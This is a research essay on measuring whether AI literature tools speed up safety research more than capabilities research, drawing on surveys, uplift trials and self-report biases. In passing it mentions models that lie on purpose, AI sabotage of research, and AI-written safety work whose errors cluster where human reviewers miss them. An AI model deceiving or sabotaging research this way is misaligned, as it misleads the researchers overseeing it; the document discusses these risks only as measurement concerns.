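Dan Braun's *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* (June 2025) is the best-known change of mind in this direction, and it also concerns experiments. A year earlier Braun, an interpretability researcher, had thought that AI could make safety research ten times faster only if it was capable enough to pose a high risk of taking over. He had since realised how much time researchers spend on work that a moderately capable agent could do.

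Braun based this on his team's work on parameter decomposition, a way of splitting a neural network's weights into simpler parts. The team would try its current method on toy models with many different settings, study the results, and then either try more settings or change the method. He thought many agents could run several rounds of this while people reviewed the most promising results. He expected his research to go three to five times faster than it had a year before, given another 6 to 12 months of work on the tools and no better AI. He estimated the speed-up in the most recent month or two at 1.5 to 2 times. Slightly more capable AI, which he still considered safe, might raise the speed-up to ten times.

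Two months later he cut his estimate, predicting that 6 to 12 months of better tools would bring a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times. His team had moved from toy models to real ones, so experiments took more than three hours instead of less than one, and the results were harder to interpret. He still believed that he had underestimated the speed-ups, but by less than he had thought. A commenter whose experiments already ran quickly agreed that researchers waste a lot of time, but doubted that agents could easily take over the tasks that waste it.

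None of this is evidence about literature tools, because the steps Braun describes don't include reading papers. But his correction matters for measuring those tools. His estimate roughly halved in two months, within a single project, because the kind of work changed. Time spent reading probably changes even more, since people read most when choosing a project and least when debugging one. If a survey reached safety researchers at the start of their projects and capabilities researchers near the end, it would show a difference between the fields that was caused by project stage.

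### Does the measurement problem apply to reading?

Much of reading doesn't depend on whether safety itself is measurable, so AI won't necessarily help less with reading about safety, even if safety is harder to measure.

The argument from measurement gives no reason to expect the two fields to gain differently from tools that find papers and extract what they report. If a safety researcher asks a tool which papers have tested lie detectors for language models, on which models, and how accurate the detectors were, she can check the answer by opening the papers, even though nobody can directly measure whether a future AI will be honest. A capabilities researcher who asks which methods have reduced the cost of training can check the answer the same way.

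The researchers then ask what the results imply. The safety researcher wants to know whether any of the detectors would catch a more capable model that lies on purpose, and the capabilities researcher wants to know whether any of the methods would work on her model. Neither question has an answer in the papers, but the capabilities researcher can try a method on a small model and find out by the next day. Bowkis and colleagues give "reaching a conclusion about the implications of a research paper" as an example of a fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria for success, so the argument does apply to this part of reading.

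It applies even more to combining papers, which is most of what a deep-research agent offers. Suppose five papers support a safety technique, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is about 1 in 3,000. If all five rely on the same questionable assumption about how misaligned models behave, it could be as high as 20 percent. A report that lists five supporting studies looks equally reassuring in both cases. Bowkis and colleagues describe this problem for AI-written safety research, and expect its mistakes to be concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. A literature report could have the same flaw. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, alignment researcher Seth Herd describes current models as "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right".

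A careful safety researcher can avoid being misled by reading the papers herself, but that takes time. In the earlier example, the tool cut a six-hour review to two hours of the researcher's time. If the safety researcher needs two more hours to check the judgments, the speed-up falls from 3 to 1.5 and her uplift from 1.154 to 1.071. If safety researchers spend 20 percent of their time on literature and capabilities researchers spend 5 percent, as assumed earlier, the differential effect is 1.04 and safety research still gains more. If both spend 20 percent, it is 0.93 and capabilities research gains more. Whether the measurement argument changes which field gains more therefore depends on how much time each spends on literature.

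A researcher in either field who skips the checking saves the full four hours, so a study that measured only time would find equal gains in both. The value of the work would differ, because the first experiment would probably expose a wrong conclusion about a training method, while a wrong conclusion about safety might last for years.

An alternative to checking every report is to evaluate the process that produces them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, draws this distinction between evaluating research and evaluating the process behind it in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* For a literature tool, evaluating the process would mean testing it on questions with known answers, then trusting it somewhat on questions without them. This works only if doing well on the first kind of question means doing well on the second, which is hard to establish when the questions are fuzzy.

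Sabotage seems a minor worry for a tool that only summarises papers, so suppose it has zero weight in the forecast's scores. If feedback didn't matter for reading either, safety would lead capabilities research by 6.27 to 5.83. If feedback keeps about a quarter of its original weight, the two fields are level, and with any more than that capabilities research leads. The scores were meant for AI assistance of every kind, so they can't settle which field gains more from help with reading. But someone who believes that even a modest part of literature work depends on fuzzy judgment should probably not expect the tool to favour safety on these grounds alone.

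### What each argument predicts

Each argument predicts something that a study of literature tools could find to be false.

| Argument | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Safety researchers gain as much as capabilities researchers from finding papers and extracting results, but less from judging what the results imply | An experiment in which the gap between fields is the same for both kinds of task |
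| Company incentives | Capabilities teams adopt the tools earlier, and companies connect them to capabilities documents first | Company records showing equal adoption and access |
| Scattered literature | General tools miss more of the relevant safety work, and adding forums and blogs helps safety researchers most | Tests in which general tools find work in both fields equally well |
| Newcomers | Gains shrink with experience, and people with equal experience gain about the same in both fields | Surveys in which experience makes no difference |
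| Computing power | Capabilities researchers save time on reading but complete few extra projects, especially where training runs are large | Company or publication records in which completed work rises as much as time saved |
| Unpublished work | Capabilities researchers inside large companies gain more than those outside | Similar gains in both groups when both use the same tool |
| The forecast's ranking | Gains are largest in agent scaffolding and training efficiency and smallest in alignment theory | A different order, or larger differences between individuals than between areas |

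The last prediction is the least certain for literature tools. An alignment theorist may read a great deal and an engineer working on agent scaffolding very little. In that case the theorist would gain more from these tools, even if the forecast is right about AI assistance in general.

If safety researchers gained less than capabilities researchers from a general tool, the reason could be that their questions need more judgment or that the tool hadn't found the right papers. An experimenter could tell these apart by giving some participants the relevant papers at the start and using the tool only to summarise them. If the gap disappeared for this group, the tool's search would be the problem and adding sources could fix it, but if the gap remained, better coverage wouldn't help much.

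## Surveys of use and self-reported gains

The easiest way to test these predictions is to ask researchers how they spend their time and how much the tools help. Nobody seems to have published separate survey results for safety and capabilities researchers who answered the same questions. One survey covers alignment researchers, a few cover literature work in other fields, and the most careful ones measure self-reported gains from AI in general.

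### Alignment researchers before ChatGPT

The AI Safety Camp team that planned tools for alignment researchers released its questionnaire with a forum post in March 2022. It received 22 responses, fewer than the team had hoped for, and some were partial because many questions were optional. About half of the respondents published mainly on the Alignment Forum, the web forum where much of the field's discussion takes place.

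The answers date from eight months before ChatGPT's release, so they describe how people worked before such tools were common. This makes them unusually useful for the uplift formula, which depends on the share of time people spent on literature without the tool. Respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas with colleagues, writing and brainstorming, and a few gave figures. One spent about 10 percent of their time reading. Another spent 20 percent reading and half programming experiments. An interpretability researcher spent 70 to 75 percent of their interpretability time on coding and debugging. If a tool made all reading three times faster, the uplift would be 1.07 for someone who spent 10 percent of their time reading and 1.15 for someone who spent 20 percent.

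The real gain would probably be smaller, because a tool can't take over all of this reading. The respondent who gave the 10 percent figure valued reading as a source of new ideas, and another got little from reading anything they hadn't already been thinking about. Summaries help people learn what a paper found, but may not do much for those who read to develop ideas.

The team also described some possible tools and asked respondents to assume the tools worked. Many strongly agreed that it would help to have an AI version of their favourite alignment researcher comment on their drafts. They also saw value in summaries of alignment research because they felt there were too many papers and posts to read. One wanted a way to check whether someone had already had the same idea under a different name. The respondent who doubted that literature tools would help alignment much said the field might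 depend more on understanding strange, half-formed ideas from a few people who know what they are doing.

Twenty-two volunteers who answered a forum post about tools for alignment can't represent today's field. Technical safety research has roughly doubled since 2022, and much of the growth is in conference papers by people who may never have used the forum. A newer survey of how safety researchers use AI is hard to find.

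### Literature work in other fields

Surveys of researchers in general do separate literature work from other tasks. For *LLMs as Research Tools*, Liao, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) emailed 107,346 authors who had claimed a profile on Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for papers. About 1.6 percent clicked through to the survey. After excluding people who quit immediately or answered too quickly, the team had 816 responses, less than 1 percent of those emailed. Most responses arrived in January 2024, and 40 percent of the respondents who gave a field worked in computer science.

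About 81 percent of respondents had used a large language model in their research. The survey covered six kinds of task. Forty-nine percent used the models at least occasionally for information seeking, which includes literature review, while 69 percent never used them to clean or analyse data. Respondents gave information seeking an average benefit rating of 3.2, behind editing at 3.4 and well ahead of the other tasks. But they also considered it one of the riskier uses, and hallucination was among the dangers they mentioned most. Junior researchers reported more use and more benefit, which fits the prediction that newcomers gain most, although the survey had no question about how much time respondents saved.

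*How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey by the publisher Elsevier in which 58 percent of researchers had used AI tools for work, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Sixty-one percent used AI to find and summarise new studies, 51 percent for literature reviews and 38 percent to analyse data. These are presumably percentages of AI users, since 61 is more than 58, which would mean that about 35 percent of everyone surveyed used AI to find and summarise studies. Elsevier sells tools for this work, so it has an interest in a high figure.

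The gap between reading tools and coding tools seems to persist outside AI. According to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. More than 80 percent had tried chatbots in their research, but 20 percent had adopted coding agents. People can try a tool without adopting it, so the real gap is probably smaller.

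If literature tools spread this easily among AI researchers too, adoption may already be high in both safety and capabilities research. The difference between the fields would then come mostly from how much people read and how well the tools handle their literature. But none of these surveys separates safety researchers from other computer scientists, and a 1 percent response rate leaves room for large selection effects, since people who care about AI tools are more likely to respond. Employers can get a more representative sample by surveying their own staff. In June 2024 the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, two large German research organisations, invited all their staff to an anonymous survey. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, a summary of the resulting paper by Chugunova and colleagues, describes the 6,215 complete responses from researchers as broadly representative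 of the two organisations.

### METR's survey of technical workers

The most careful survey of gains covers AI tools in general and sampled people who program. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR recruited them largely through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff's contacts. About 2 percent of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their networks. About 70 percent of participants were paid, on average $200. Half regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

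METR asked people three questions about the value of their work: how long they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's; how many equally skilled copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them; and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median answers implied gains of 1.4 to 2 times. When METR asked about speed instead, the median gain was 3 times. METR had expected Cadillac tasks to make the gap between speed and value even wider.

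The spread among the three value answers matters more for comparing fields. METR wrote its questions about time and fraction of value so that the answers would be roughly reciprocals, since someone who would have needed two months would have produced half the value in one, but the answers didn't match. Asking safety researchers the question with the median of 1.4 and capabilities researchers the one with the median of 2 would give a differential effect of 0.7 even if the two groups had identical gains. The earlier worked examples of literature tools had differential effects between about 1.04 and 1.35, so a change of wording could easily outweigh the effect.

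The same people put their value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. Their answers were fairly consistent, and METR removed only 10 of 359 for poor quality, but consistent answers can still be wrong. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of 10 times or more on at least two measures. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change in value. METR also asked what share of their salary people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29 percent. It considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit and partly because an AI model estimated the salaries.

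METR hasn't published separate results for safety and capabilities researchers. It asked participants how they divided their working time and how heavily they used AI for each activity, but says it lacked the capacity to analyse everything it collected. Those answers might already show how gains vary with the mix of work, though they probably cover too few safety researchers to compare the two fields.

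### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

An AI company employs both safety and capabilities researchers and can survey them under the same conditions. Anthropic has surveyed its staff several times, and the gains they report have grown quickly.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. Posting the questionnaire in internal chat channels brought 68 responses, and messaging 207 people in 20 teams brought the other 64. Respondents reported using Claude in 59 percent of their work, with an average productivity gain of 50 percent. From memory, they put the figures for a year earlier at 28 percent and 20 percent. They also estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise. Anthropic acknowledges that because the answers weren't anonymous, some people may have rated their employer's product too favorably.

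Most of the survey's questions concerned code, and the most common daily uses were debugging and understanding code, so the reading it covered was mostly of programs. Anthropic broke down its records of Claude Code sessions by team. The team that pre-trains new models used 54.6 percent of its sessions to build new features, much of that to run extra experiments. The Alignment & Safety and Post-training teams used 7.5 and 7.4 percent of theirs, respectively, for front-end work such as data visualisations. But Anthropic published self-reported gains only for all respondents combined, though it could presumably have calculated them by team, since it knew who had answered.

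Anthropic's next published figure came from 16 people. A comment on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the technical report on Claude Opus 4.6, which gives gains from 30 to 700 percent with a mean of 152 percent. Without one 700 percent answer, the mean would be about 115 percent.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about Mythos Preview, a more capable model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This condition should exclude some of the extra work that people take on only because AI makes it easy. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own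 biases, but it finds the overall claim plausible.

### What METR and Redwood Research objected to

Anthropic also used the 16-person survey as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this evidence too weak. On the crucial question, the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", which doesn't distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 45 percent chance. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's summary of the original review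 treats this as wrongly counting a missing answer as a no.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, and it agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its objections still matter when comparing two fields. Safety and capabilities researchers may feel differently about a survey that could trigger stricter safeguards and slow a release, and if so, a leading title would push their answers in different directions.

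Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects to the fourfold figure. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey, including the wording of the question and how long people spent on it. It also listed several things that "productivity uplift" could mean:

- how many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to be equally well off;
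- how many times larger the staff would have to be, without AI, for the company to be equally well off;
- how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI;
- what share of the work AI systems now do.

A survey answer of "fourfold" means very different things depending on how respondents interpret the question. Having four times as many people is worth less than having the same people work four times as fast, because some work has to happen in sequence. Having AI do 90 percent of the work is also worth much less than a tenfold speed-up, because the work it does may be the easy part.

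Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the first item on the list was about 1.55 times, and it thought well-informed Anthropic staff would give an answer closer to 1.5 than 4. Redwood calculated that if everyone at the company worked the equivalent of four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. The post's forecast for AI that can automate coding would then move from four years away to about 1.3 years. It therefore matters a great deal whether Anthropic's staff meant the first item or the third, but readers of the published figure couldn't tell.

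For future surveys, Redwood wanted Anthropic to publish the question and an outside party to run the interviews. Redwood would rather interview people who understand the different meanings of uplift than a representative sample. That seems sensible for estimating a single company's gain. But if more people in safety than in capabilities have thought about uplift, a survey comparing the two fields would get more careful answers from safety.

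### When an error cancels

The best evidence that people misjudge their own gains comes from METR's trial in early 2025, in which 16 experienced developers overestimated AI's effect on their task times by about 40 percentage points on average. METR knows of no other study that both asked people about their gains and measured them experimentally on the same scale. In METR's 2026 survey, the retrospective estimate of a 1.3 times gain for March 2025 is close to what the trial's developers had believed. Because those developers were badly wrong, the match is weak evidence of the true gain at that time.

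Anthropic suggests that its own staff may be less wrong about their gains, because they tend to keep for themselves the kinds of tasks that METR linked to poor results, such as work in large codebases the developer already knows well. This is possible, but Anthropic hasn't tested it with a trial.

A comparison between fields can survive some error. Suppose each group reports its true uplift multiplied by some inflation factor. If the factor is the same for both, it disappears when one reported uplift is divided by the other. If it isn't, the reported differential effect is wrong by the ratio of the two factors. With invented numbers, suppose safety researchers report an uplift of 1.5 and capabilities researchers report 2.0:

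| Inflation in safety | Inflation in capabilities | True safety uplift | True capabilities uplift | True differential effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.54 | 0.75 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.02 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 0.55 |

If the survey answers are accurate, capabilities research gains a third more than safety research. That no longer holds if capabilities researchers inflate their gains by at least a third more than safety researchers do. Inflation by a factor of 1.5 is plausible. For example, people who believe that AI cuts their time by 20 percent report an uplift of 1.25, but if it actually adds 20 percent, their true uplift is 0.83.

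Two groups that overestimate their time savings by the same number of percentage points may have different inflation factors. Suppose AI cuts the time for a set of tasks by 10 percent in safety research and 30 percent in capabilities research, and both groups overestimate the saving by 40 percentage points. The true uplifts are 1.11 and 1.43, so the differential effect is 0.78. The reported uplifts are 2.0 and 3.33, which give a ratio of 0.60 and make the gap look wider than it is.

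Literature tools can produce the opposite distortion. Suppose people in both fields remember the agent's twenty minutes on the earlier six-hour review but forget the time they spent checking its report. They would think the tool made the review 18 times faster instead of three. With the earlier literature shares of 20 percent in safety and 5 percent in capabilities, the perceived uplifts are 1.23 and 1.05. The differential effect then appears to be 1.17 instead of 1.115, because the mistake inflates perceived uplift more in the field with the larger literature share.

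The two fields may also misjudge their time savings in different ways. Bad summaries tend to come to light sooner in capabilities research, so researchers there may remember the time they lost to them when filling in a survey, while safety researchers report the full saving, which would inflate safety's results. But safety researchers have probably heard more about METR's trial, and some will have lowered their estimates because of it.

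### Why METR's own staff reported the smallest gains

METR's staff reported the lowest value gains of any subgroup in its survey. They work mostly on safety research, so this result is the closest thing in these surveys to a comparison between safety and capabilities research, although METR didn't intend it as one. METR offers four explanations for the result, which have different implications for that comparison.

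Safety researchers may know about the gap between perceived and actual gains and correct for it, which would make their answers more accurate than those of other respondents, who would still overstate their gains. Or they may correct too far and underreport their own gains. In both cases, a survey would understate safety's gain relative to capabilities.

Under METR's remaining explanations, its staff really do gain less from AI. They may do a different mix of tasks, or they may be less able to move their time towards the tasks on which AI helps most (a low elasticity of substitution in Cunningham's formula). If either is true, correcting their answers upwards would introduce an error.

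METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff gave more accurate answers, but says this is hard to support. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced software engineer would have needed, without AI, for tasks that seven of METR's technical staff had done with Claude Code. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR regards as a soft upper limit on the true gain. The same analysis for other respondents would show whether METR's staff save less time on comparable tasks. If they save just as much but report less, the difference lies in how they answer.

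### A questionnaire for both fields

METR's value questions are a good starting point for a survey comparing safety with capabilities research. The main additions would be questions about literature work and enough detail about respondents to place them in a field. METR suggests that AI companies survey managers or productivity researchers, whose answers might be less biased, rather than the people doing the work. But a manager may not know how much time each researcher spends reading, so a survey about literature tools needs both groups.

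| Question | Why ask it |
|---|---|
| How long would it have taken you, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's? | The same wording in both fields keeps differences between questions out of the comparison |
| How long would last month's literature searches and reviews have taken with only your usual chatbot and search engine, counting the time you spent checking? | It isolates research-synthesis tools and compares them with what people would otherwise have used |
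| How many of last month's reviews would you have done without the tool? | It shows how much of the saving is on work of lower value |
| What share of your time went to literature before you used such a tool, and what share does now? | The uplift formula needs the earlier share |
| What is your current project, what is it for and what stage is it at? | Outside raters can sort projects into fields by one standard and allow for people reading more at the start |
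| For managers: how much less valuable would your team's work have been without AI, and without literature tools? | A manager can judge output without relying on how fast the work felt |
| Have you read about studies in which people overestimated their gains from AI? | It helps to show whether one field corrects its answers more than the other |

Asking respondents to compare a research tool with their usual chatbot is an important change from March 2026, when Anthropic asked its staff to imagine having no AI at all. Comparing a deep-research agent with no AI would count gains that an ordinary chatbot already provides as gains from the agent.

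Among managers, those who oversee both safety and capabilities teams give the most useful answers. They may exaggerate the gains, but are likely to do so similarly for both teams, so more of the error cancels when the teams are compared. Few people have this role, and they may have reasons to present one team in a better light, so their answers can only supplement those of other respondents.

Finding enough safety researchers would be harder than writing the questions. Suppose, as an invented but not extreme case, that about two-thirds of the answers in each field fall between half and twice the median. A survey would then need about 110 people in each field to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a differential effect of 1.3. Detecting an effect of 1.1 would take about 830 in each field, more than the estimated 600 people in technical safety organisations. If 2 percent of those 600 responded,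 the rate among people METR emailed, the survey would get 12 answers. At the 31 percent rate Anthropic got by messaging its own staff, it would get about 186. Recruiting through employers therefore looks essential. METR advises companies to keep their surveys short, since many of its participants complained of fatigue.

Surveys have an advantage in reaching people who rely heavily on AI, because they don't ask anyone to give up a tool. In February 2026 METR reported that more developers were declining to join its trial because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably biased its estimate downwards.

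Repeating the survey with the same people would partly solve the self-report problem. Suppose safety researchers report a gain of 1.5 one year and 1.8 the next, while capabilities researchers report 2.0 and then 2.2. The reported gain has grown by a factor of 1.2 in safety and 1.1 in capabilities. If each group overstates its gain by a constant factor, that factor cancels out, even if it is 1.1 for safety and 1.5 for capabilities. The differential effect has then risen by about 9 percent, whatever its initial level. Following the same people also removes much of the variation between individuals, so the survey would need a smaller sample.

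The inflation factors might change between the two rounds if, for example, a well-publicised trial made people more cautious, particularly in the field that pays more attention to such trials. METR wants to repeat its survey with the same participants, which would let it compare their forecast of a 2.5-times gain in March 2027 with what they report then.

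## Controlled experiments

A controlled experiment measures how long work takes without AI by having people do some of it that way, whereas surveys rely on people's guesses. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares safety researchers with capabilities researchers. METR has run two experiments with software developers, which show how such a trial works and how it can fail. Several small trials have covered literature work, mostly in medicine.

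### How an uplift trial works

Suppose a researcher has eight questions to answer from the literature. She first writes down how long she expects each to take. The experimenter then flips a coin for each question to decide whether she may use the research-synthesis tool, and the researcher records how long she works until she is satisfied with the answer. If she chose for herself, she would probably use the tool on the questions that suit it, and the comparison would mix the effect of the tool with the effect of her choices. Because the coin flips are unrelated to difficulty, with enough questions the two groups are about equally hard, and any remaining difference in time comes from the tool.

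Comparing the natural logarithms of completion times keeps a few very long tasks from dominating the result. A tool that halves the time for every task saves one hour on a two-hour task and five hours on a ten-hour one, but it lowers the logarithm of the time by 0.69 in both cases. The difference between the average logarithms is therefore the logarithm of the speed uplift.

A trial like this measures the effect of being allowed to use the tool. Tasks still count toward the tool group when the researcher chooses not to use the tool. That suits a comparison between fields, since a tool that safety researchers don't use does little for safety.

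### METR's first developer trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers submitted 246 tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

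The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. METR also paid experts in economics and machine learning for accurate forecasts, and they predicted cuts of 39 and 38 percent, respectively. Tasks with AI took 19 percent longer, an uplift of about 0.84. Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, an overestimate of about 40 points.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks were much more accurate than their forecasts of AI's effect. By chance, the coin flips had assigned slightly harder tasks to the AI side, so the raw averages showed a 34 percent slowdown. METR corrected for this by comparing tasks with similar forecasts, which reduced the slowdown to 19 percent.

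METR also labelled screen recordings of the work in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and a smaller share reading and searching for information, which is the kind of time research-synthesis tools are meant to save. But the time they spent writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it, together with longer idle periods, outweighed these savings.

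Of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, Becker and colleagues found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. They warn against generalising and say their results are consistent with large gains for people working on unfamiliar code. These developers are more like an alignment researcher who has followed one line of work for five years than a newcomer to the field. The trial therefore fits the prediction that newcomers gain most from literature tools, though it didn't test it.

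### Tasks that people keep back

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The tools were better by then. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

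METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because of who took part and what they submitted. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", because the same work would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take that risk. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than measured.

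Withheld tasks distort a comparison between two fields most when one field withholds more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers in both fields answer half of their literature questions 1.2 times faster with the tool and the other half three times faster. The geometric mean speed-up is then 1.90 in both fields. If capabilities researchers withhold half of the questions on which the tool helps most, their measured speed-up falls to 1.63. If safety researchers withhold none, the tool appears to speed up safety research 1.17 times as much as capabilities research, when the true ratio is 1. Researchers who already depend on these tools have the strongest reason to withhold questions, so the error would tend to overstate the relative gain in the field that uses the tools less.

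Some developers also abandoned tasks once they learned they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. Others lost track of their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. A trial of a deep-research agent would have the same timing problem, because its users can also do other work while it runs.

One remedy METR is considering is to set the tasks itself, so that developers can't withhold them. Another is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial. That would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but it would discourage even more people from joining and require a larger sample.

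### Trials of literature tools

The trial closest to AI research tested running code rather than reading. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), five people tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each person attempted ten papers, five with OpenAI's Codex agent and five with ordinary web search. In the web-search sessions, participants could not use generative AI, including the summaries that search engines now show. In 19 of the 25 Codex sessions, the agent needed no help once a person had started it. It set up software and ran code. It also helped people find a project's main scripts and get through its documentation quickly, which is the closest this trial comes to literature work.

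Two junior researchers in a British experiment separately carried out a full literature review on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*). One used Google and Google Scholar, and the other used the paper-search tools Elicit and Consensus along with Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4. Both had the same briefing, and senior staff reviewed their work. The authors call it a case study because two people can differ in speed for reasons unrelated to AI.

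Medical researchers have tested narrower tasks. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers each extracted 360 pieces of information from reports of clinical trials, half of them with suggestions from an AI model called LEADS. In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, two people picked the ten most relevant studies from lists of 100, some of which an AI system had already ranked. In *Impact of a mobile reference application*, 37 physicians, nurses and technicians looked up technical facts about pacemakers and similar implants, using conventional search, AI search or a specialised app.

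| Task | People | Times faster with AI | Quality with AI | Likeness to AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a result from a paper | 5 | 2.1 | Not measured | Some of the papers are on machine learning, but the work is running code |
| Reviewing evidence on a policy question | 2 | 1.3 | About the same in the final version | The product is like a deep-research report, on a different subject |
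| Extracting data from clinical trials | 2 | 1.4 | 85 percent correct, against 80 percent | Like collecting results from many papers in one table |
| Picking relevant studies from a list | 2 | 1.8 | 71 percent more of the relevant studies | Like sorting through search results |
| Looking up facts about implants | 37 | 4.7 | 80 percent correct, against 57 percent | Much shorter questions than a researcher usually asks |

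The review took 90.5 hours with AI and 117.75 without. This was the smallest speed-up in the table, and the review was the only one of these tasks that continued until a client accepted a report. The AI-assisted researcher spent 56 percent less time analysing papers and 43 percent less time combining them. But the client found that researcher's first draft weaker, and revising it took 27 hours, compared with 18 for the other report. Measured only up to the first draft, the speed-up would have been 1.57 instead of 1.30. The two reports shared only four references, out of about 20 each. Neither list was wrong, so it is hard to say what either researcher missed.

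*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of the research. Studies have concentrated on time savings and on how accurately AI screens papers, and have mostly ignored the quality of the finished review and the total time it takes, including human checking. Large claims need particular care because a review that spans months may involve far fewer months of actual work. *Completing A Systematic Review in Hours instead of Months* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a clinician needs about an hour and a half with its agent, but dividing a review's calendar time by that figure doesn't give an uplift.

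The errors in the implant study are the most worrying for AI research. AI search answered 29 of 148 questions wrongly, usually in a confident tone, and the errors were concentrated in questions that required combining several technical facts. K4DD's *AI and Rapid Evidence Reviews* (2026), which reports on a pilot in a British development programme, similarly found the tools useful in the early stages of a review but of limited help with complex questions. If safety researchers ask more such questions than capabilities researchers do, these results suggest that they would gain less from the tools, as the argument from feedback predicts.

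None of these trials gave a current deep-research agent to AI researchers, and most used models that are now old, so today's speed-ups may be much larger. Still, the review suggests that the factor of three assumed in the earlier examples may be too high. With a speed-up of 1.3, and literature shares of 20 percent in safety and 5 percent in capabilities, the uplifts are 1.049 and 1.012, and the differential effect falls from 1.115 to 1.04.

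### What to compare the tool with

The implant study also shows how much the result depends on the control, which represents what people would use without the AI tool. People took 264 seconds per question with conventional search, 56 with AI search and 53 with the specialised app. AI search was almost five times as fast as conventional search and much more accurate. But it saved no time compared with the app, and people got only 80 percent of the answers right, compared with 96 percent with the app. For a hospital that already has the app, the comparison with the app is the relevant one when deciding whether to adopt AI search.

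People who run uplift trials disagree about controls. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had conducted such studies in areas including biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and work. Some of their studies limited the control group to basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that trials compare AI coding assistants with editors that already completed lines of code automatically, and that the result is "always relative to something". Of the two coding-tool trials described above, METR's allowed search engines that use AI behind the scenes, while the reproduction trial banned AI summaries in search results.

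The choice of control matters even more when comparing two fields, because a control can put one at a disadvantage. In a hypothetical example, a typical literature question takes two hours with a new deep-research agent in both fields.

| Control | Safety: hours without the agent | Capabilities: hours without the agent | Safety speed-up | Capabilities speed-up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly search engine only | 7 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
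| Any search engine, no AI | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Usual chatbot and search engine | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| Last year's deep-research agent | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.00 |

The first control biases the comparison even though everyone gets the same search engine, because it excludes the forum posts and company blogs that safety researchers rely on more than capabilities researchers do. A safety researcher therefore takes seven hours to answer a question she would otherwise answer in five. Much of the agent's apparent advantage for safety comes from removing these sources.

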